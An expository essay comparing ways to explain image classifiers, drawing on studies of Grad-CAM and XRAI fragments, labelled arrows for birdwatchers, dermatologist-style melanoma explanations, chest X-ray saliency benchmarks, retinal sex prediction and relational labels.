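The useful level of abstraction varies with the kind of image, even for one reader with one purpose. A birdwatcher can point to a marsh wren's white eyebrow and name it, but an ophthalmologist has no name for whatever distinguishes a man's retina from a woman's, although classifiers can tell them apart. The right level depends largely on whether people in the field share words for the evidence, whether the evidence is in one part of the image, and whether the label names a thing or a situation.

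### Objects, rooms and landscapes

The kind of picture can determine which of two pixel-level methods people find easier to read. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) used 60 photographs of objects (lighthouses and windmills), rooms (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). They applied Grad-CAM and XRAI separately to a ResNet-152 to select 5% of each photograph, and blacked out the rest. For comparison, they also kept the areas that 25 people had looked at most while classifying the photographs, and the areas that people had outlined as most relevant.

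In the first experiment, 24 people read a label for one second, then saw a fragment and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Wrong labels came from any of the other five classes, so people could reject "desert" for a dark square without knowing what the square was. A second experiment, with 24 new people, made this harder by taking the wrong label from the same kind of picture, such as "dining room" for an office. In the third experiment, 32 of these participants rated from 1 to 10 how well each fragment depicted its label. The table gives the error rates from the second experiment, with the ratings in brackets.

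| What chose the fragment | Objects | Rooms | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's gaze | 4.0% (9.4) | 6.2% (7.0) | 12.9% (7.2) |
| People's outlines | 4.2% (9.7) | 9.0% (6.8) | 10.4% (7.0) |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% (6.7) | 6.0% (7.2) | 15.0% (7.0) |
| XRAI | 7.5% (8.6) | 16.2% (4.5) | 19.4% (5.7) |

People had the most trouble with Grad-CAM's fragments for objects and with XRAI's for rooms. Response times followed the same pattern: for objects, people took 1,059 milliseconds with Grad-CAM and 947 with XRAI, while for rooms they took 976 with Grad-CAM and 1,292 with XRAI. The evidence is weaker for landscapes, where the two methods' error rates in the second experiment did not differ significantly. XRAI's advantage for objects also appeared only in the second experiment and the ratings.

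The fragments suggest why. XRAI tends to select single areas with clear edges. That suits a lighthouse, but in a room it often picked out a chair seat, a table leg or a computer screen that looked like a dark square. Grad-CAM's looser regions often included the dishes on a dining table, which reveal what kind of room it is. For lighthouses and windmills, Grad-CAM tended to show the base and some of the surroundings but miss the more distinctive top. Kapishnikov and colleagues had evaluated XRAI on ImageNet, where most photographs centre on one object, so their tests were unlikely to reveal the problem with rooms.

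The experiments covered only two classes of each kind and one network. They also removed the context that a heatmap normally leaves in place. Anyone who sees a heatmap over the complete photograph can tell that the dark square on the desk is a monitor.

Müller and colleagues gave the same fragments to the network and checked whether the right label was among its five highest-scoring ones. For objects, it was for 50% of XRAI's fragments and 30% of Grad-CAM's, so XRAI was the better method for the network as well as for people. For rooms, the figure was zero with every kind of fragment. However, the network had a harder task than people did, because it had 365 labels to choose from rather than two and had not been trained on pictures that were almost entirely black. When the researchers uncovered more of each room, XRAI's selections worked better for the network than the other methods' once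 about a quarter of the picture was visible. People never saw these larger selections, but the result suggests that the regions most informative to a classifier can be hard for people to recognise in isolation.

### Pointing and naming

Fields with an established vocabulary have their own way of explaining images. In *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022) report that in several years of reading radiology and ophthalmology journals and bird guides, they never saw a heatmap used to explain how to classify an image, except in work on deep learning. Experts use arrows and words, as in a figure about glaucoma where arrowheads mark wasted tissue beside the optic disc and arrows mark notches in the disc's rim.

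Experts also use comparisons to explain their decisions. In an interview, a birdwatcher identified a photograph as a Bell's vireo by circling parts of it and describing them. The legs were thicker than a warbler's, which made it a vireo. The markings around the eye were faint, and the greenish tinge counted against a gray vireo, the species most easily confused with it. A heatmap could have highlighted the same legs, eye and back without conveying these comparisons.

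Pazzani and colleagues asked 21 expert birdwatchers to rate explanations from 1 to 7. Labelled arrows received median ratings of 7 for emphasising the right areas and 6.5 for being worth recommending. Grad-CAM heatmaps received 3 and 2. The explanations differed in content as well as form, because the arrows were based on bird guides and the heatmaps on a network.

In a second experiment, which removed most of that difference, 336 students learned to distinguish three pairs of similar species, such as Western and Clark's grebes. After each guess, all the students saw the right answer. One group also saw arrows labelled with the names of the distinguishing features, and another also saw heatmaps that the researchers had drawn by hand over the same features. For every pair, students with labelled arrows needed significantly fewer attempts to reach nine correct answers out of ten. Students with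 heatmaps learned no faster than those who saw only the answer.

This is good evidence that naming a feature can help beyond showing where it is, although a group shown unlabelled arrows would have revealed how much of the benefit came from pointing more precisely. But the evidence is about people learning to identify birds, and an explanation that helps them may misdescribe a classifier. Pazzani and colleagues trained two networks on the same photographs with different random starting weights, and Grad-CAM highlighted a different field mark for each. They would tell a birdwatcher about both marks, which is sensible for teaching, but as an explanation of either network it would apparently cite a mark that network didn't use.

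Another proposed test is whether people can tell an explanation from an expert's. A program that recited the field guide entry for whatever species the classifier chose would do very well, because the test measures plausibility rather than whether the explanation matches how the classifier decided. Plausible explanations are easy to write in domains with a rich vocabulary.

### Explanations in dermatologists' terms

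A classifier can instead learn to detect the features that experts use. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024), 14 dermatologists marked features such as white lines, or black dots near the edge, on 3,611 magnified images of melanomas and ordinary moles. A network learned to detect these features, and the system diagnosed melanoma whenever it found at least two that indicate melanoma. It named the features it found and outlined them on the image. Dermatologists who advised on the design had objected that coloured heatmaps hid the lesion.

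The system's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network, so using the vocabulary did not reduce its overall accuracy. Clinicians' balanced accuracy was 66.2% when they diagnosed lesions alone, 72.3% when they saw the system's diagnosis, and 73.2% when they also saw its explanation. The diagnosis clearly helped, but the further gain from the explanation was not statistically significant among the 116 participants. The explanation did raise their confidence by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%.

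People who share a vocabulary don't always apply it the same way. Chanda and colleagues measured how much the features chosen by two clinicians for the same lesion overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each chose two features and they had one in common, the overlap would be 0.5. The average was only 0.28. The average overlap between the system and the clinicians was about the same, at 0.27.

Some of the vocabulary was also uninformative. The system's most common explanation for an ordinary mole was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that resembles a melanoma, because one annotator had chosen that term for most of the moles. That term doesn't identify any visible property that a clinician could check.

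Familiarity with the terms may matter too. Clinicians who took part in scientific discussions of dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, gained more from the explanations than others did. Those who rarely practised it had the largest drop in accuracy when shown the explanations. The correlation with experience was weak (0.2), but it fits the complaint from experienced users of the bird app that general terms were not informative enough.

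A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a small benefit from explanations. 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 lesions each, and their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the system's diagnoses alone to 82.7% with explanations added. That is a gain of less than half a lesion per person, and 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations. The researchers suggest that explanations helped this time because the classifier was better, participants had fewer other tasks, and the system showed only its most confident explanation instead of every feature it had detected.

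The dermatologists always saw the explanations on their second pass through the same images. The researchers cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, but no comparison group saw the diagnoses without explanations both times, so the second look could account for some of the gain.

In the 2024 system, the diagnosis followed from the detected features by the two-feature rule. The 2025 network has separate outputs for the features and the diagnosis. This change let it learn from images without marked features and made it a better classifier, but the diagnosis no longer has to depend on the listed features. An explanation can therefore list the features correctly and still omit the basis for the diagnosis.

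Such systems remain less common than ones that explain with pictures. Of 26 papers on explaining skin cancer classifiers, *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* counts 17 with image-based explanations and eight with text in terms familiar to dermatologists. However, *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review from July 2026, warns that saliency maps are often noisy and can change substantially after small changes to the image.

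### When the label is already a medical finding

On a chest X-ray, the label often names the visible evidence. A radiologist who reads "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) mainly needs to know where it is. Heatmaps should suit this need, and *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they mark the right place.

Radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a heatmap method scored a hit if the brightest point on its map fell inside the outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven methods, but its hit rate was significantly lower than that of a separate group of radiologists for seven of the ten findings. The classifier was very good at detecting tubes, pacemakers and other devices, but Grad-CAM hit them only 36% of the time, compared with 93% for the radiologists. Grad-CAM trailed the radiologists most on findings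 that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presented the results as a warning about heatmaps.

Saporta and colleagues point out that a miss could be the fault of the map or the classifier. *MedicalPatchNet* helps to separate the two. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, cut each X-ray into 64 square patches, have the same network score each patch by itself, and average the scores:

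$$Z = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the score that patch $i$ gives a finding. The patches affect the result only through these scores, so a map of the scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed. The design was almost as accurate as an ordinary network, with an average AUC of 0.907 across the ten findings, compared with 0.908. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

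The exact maps had an average hit rate of 0.485 on the same X-rays, better than Grad-CAM's 0.376 but far below the radiologists' 0.814. A map can therefore describe the classifier correctly and still miss the radiologists' outline about half the time. Radiologists tend to outline the whole organ when a heart is enlarged, for example, while a classifier may need only its edges. The hit rate is useful for judging whether a map helps someone find the abnormality, but it is a poor test of faithfulness to the classifier.

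Some errors are useful to an auditor. When the classifiers wrongly reported a collapsed lung in one X-ray, the patch map and the three other maps all highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. A radiologist can easily recognize the tube, so in this case showing the location was enough. The choice between methods may also matter less for chest X-rays than for photographs of rooms. In the ten radiographs shown in *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis, Grad-CAM and XRAI mostly highlight similar regions.

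### Evidence that nobody has named

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists can't do this better than chance. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted that nobody had replicated the result. Others have since come close. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), clinicians built a network without writing code, and it reached an AUC of 0.93 on photographs like those it had trained on. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% at another hospital.

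Heatmaps have not settled which part of the eye these networks use. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, one study points to the fovea, the small pit responsible for the sharpest vision, and another to the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Both could be right, since Pazzani and colleagues' two networks learned different marks from the same birds. Even if the region were known, an ophthalmologist would still not know what to look for there.

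The evidence that the code-free network uses the fovea came from diseased eyes: at the second hospital, it identified sex correctly in 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of those with disease at the fovea. This comparison is similar to covering part of an image and seeing how the output changes, but it is less controlled, because patients with foveal disease may differ in age and their photographs may be worse in other ways. Disease doesn't always remove the evidence of sex. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) trained networks to identify sex from retinas damaged by diabetes, and suggests that the damage itself may differ between men and women.

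Most concept-level methods help little here. TCAV needs pictures of the concept, a concept bottleneck needs labels for it, and a language model can list only what people have described. CRAFT could still group similar patches without naming what they share, but ophthalmologists have looked at thousands of retinas without noticing the difference, so they might see nothing special in the patches.

Another approach is to measure features that nobody would normally judge by eye. Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues measured features of retinal photographs and combined them statistically to estimate sex. Later work used such measurements to build a "fundus sex index", a single number for how male or female a retina appears. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) presents this kind of analysis as an alternative to heatmaps and examines how the index relates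 to height and eye length. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) extends the work to illness and smoking, but still describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

A measured quantity can become a concept once people learn to recognise it, so this work may eventually supply the missing vocabulary. But an index that predicts sex shows one way to read it from a retina, and a network may use another. To test the network, researchers would do better to fit the measurements to its scores, including its mistakes, than to the patients' recorded sex. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly fitted their concept weights to a scene classifier's labels. If the measurements reproduced most of the network's scores, researchers could alter one measured feature in a photograph and check whether the score changed.

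Requiring a classifier to use existing terms would avoid the problem, but it would also prevent the discovery. In their 2024 study, Chanda and colleagues trained their system to look for what dermatologists look for, and accepted that it might lose the ability to find patterns that people miss. That may be a good trade-off for melanoma, where a doctor has to check the answer, but it makes little sense for the retina, where researchers want to find the unnamed pattern.

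### Labels that depend on relations

Sometimes every part has a name and a clear location, but the evidence is how the parts are related. As with the table beside the bed, neither a heatmap nor a weighted sum of parts can express such a relation. Either could give the same explanation of "dangerous" for a person standing on a railway line and for the same person on the platform beside it, because both photographs show a person and rails.

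Adding the concept "person on the rails" solves this case. The sets of images in the railway experiments conveyed this concept without words. Choosing which relations to include is difficult. With 20 kinds of object and three relations ("on", "beside" and "facing"), there are $20 \times 19 \times 3 = 1{,}140$ possible concepts that relate two different kinds. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, people missed many concepts even in a list of 16. Someone who knows the domain has to select a few, such as distance from the track, which had the largest effect on people's ratings in the railway experiments.

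"Dangerous" also depends on facts outside the picture, such as whether trains still use the line. A classifier can use only visible signs of these facts, such as rust on the rails. The explanation "because a train could come" might justify the label well but cite something the classifier had no way to detect.

"Old" raises a different problem because the evidence for it depends on the object. Peeling paint suggests an old boat, wrinkles an old face and faded colours an old photograph. This helps explain why "look, boat or picture" was the best general rule that Newman and colleagues could extract from people's reasons. A local explanation such as "the boat's paint is peeling" can be clear and easy to check, even if no short list of concepts covers everything the classifier labels "old". A heatmap over the hull would also help, provided the viewer knows what a new boat looks like, but the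 faded photograph has no particular place to highlight.

MedicalPatchNet is one way to test whether a domain requires relations between distant parts. Its patches can't exchange information, so if it matches an ordinary classifier, the label can be predicted without those relations. It did match for most chest findings, but it did worse for pneumonia, where larger patches helped. It fell slightly further behind on photographs of everyday scenes with several objects than on X-rays. Wienholt and colleagues also give the example of congestion in the lungs, which often involves both an enlarged heart and cloudy areas on the two sides of the chest. Because the model averages over patches, it can add up the evidence from each place but can't give the combination any extra weight.

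The comparison shows what the task requires, but an ordinary classifier may use relations even when it doesn't need them. To test a particular classifier, someone could edit the photograph so that the same person stands on the platform instead of the rails. If this edit removes most of the score for "dangerous", and moving the person the same distance along the rails has little effect, the classifier is probably responding to the person's position relative to the track.
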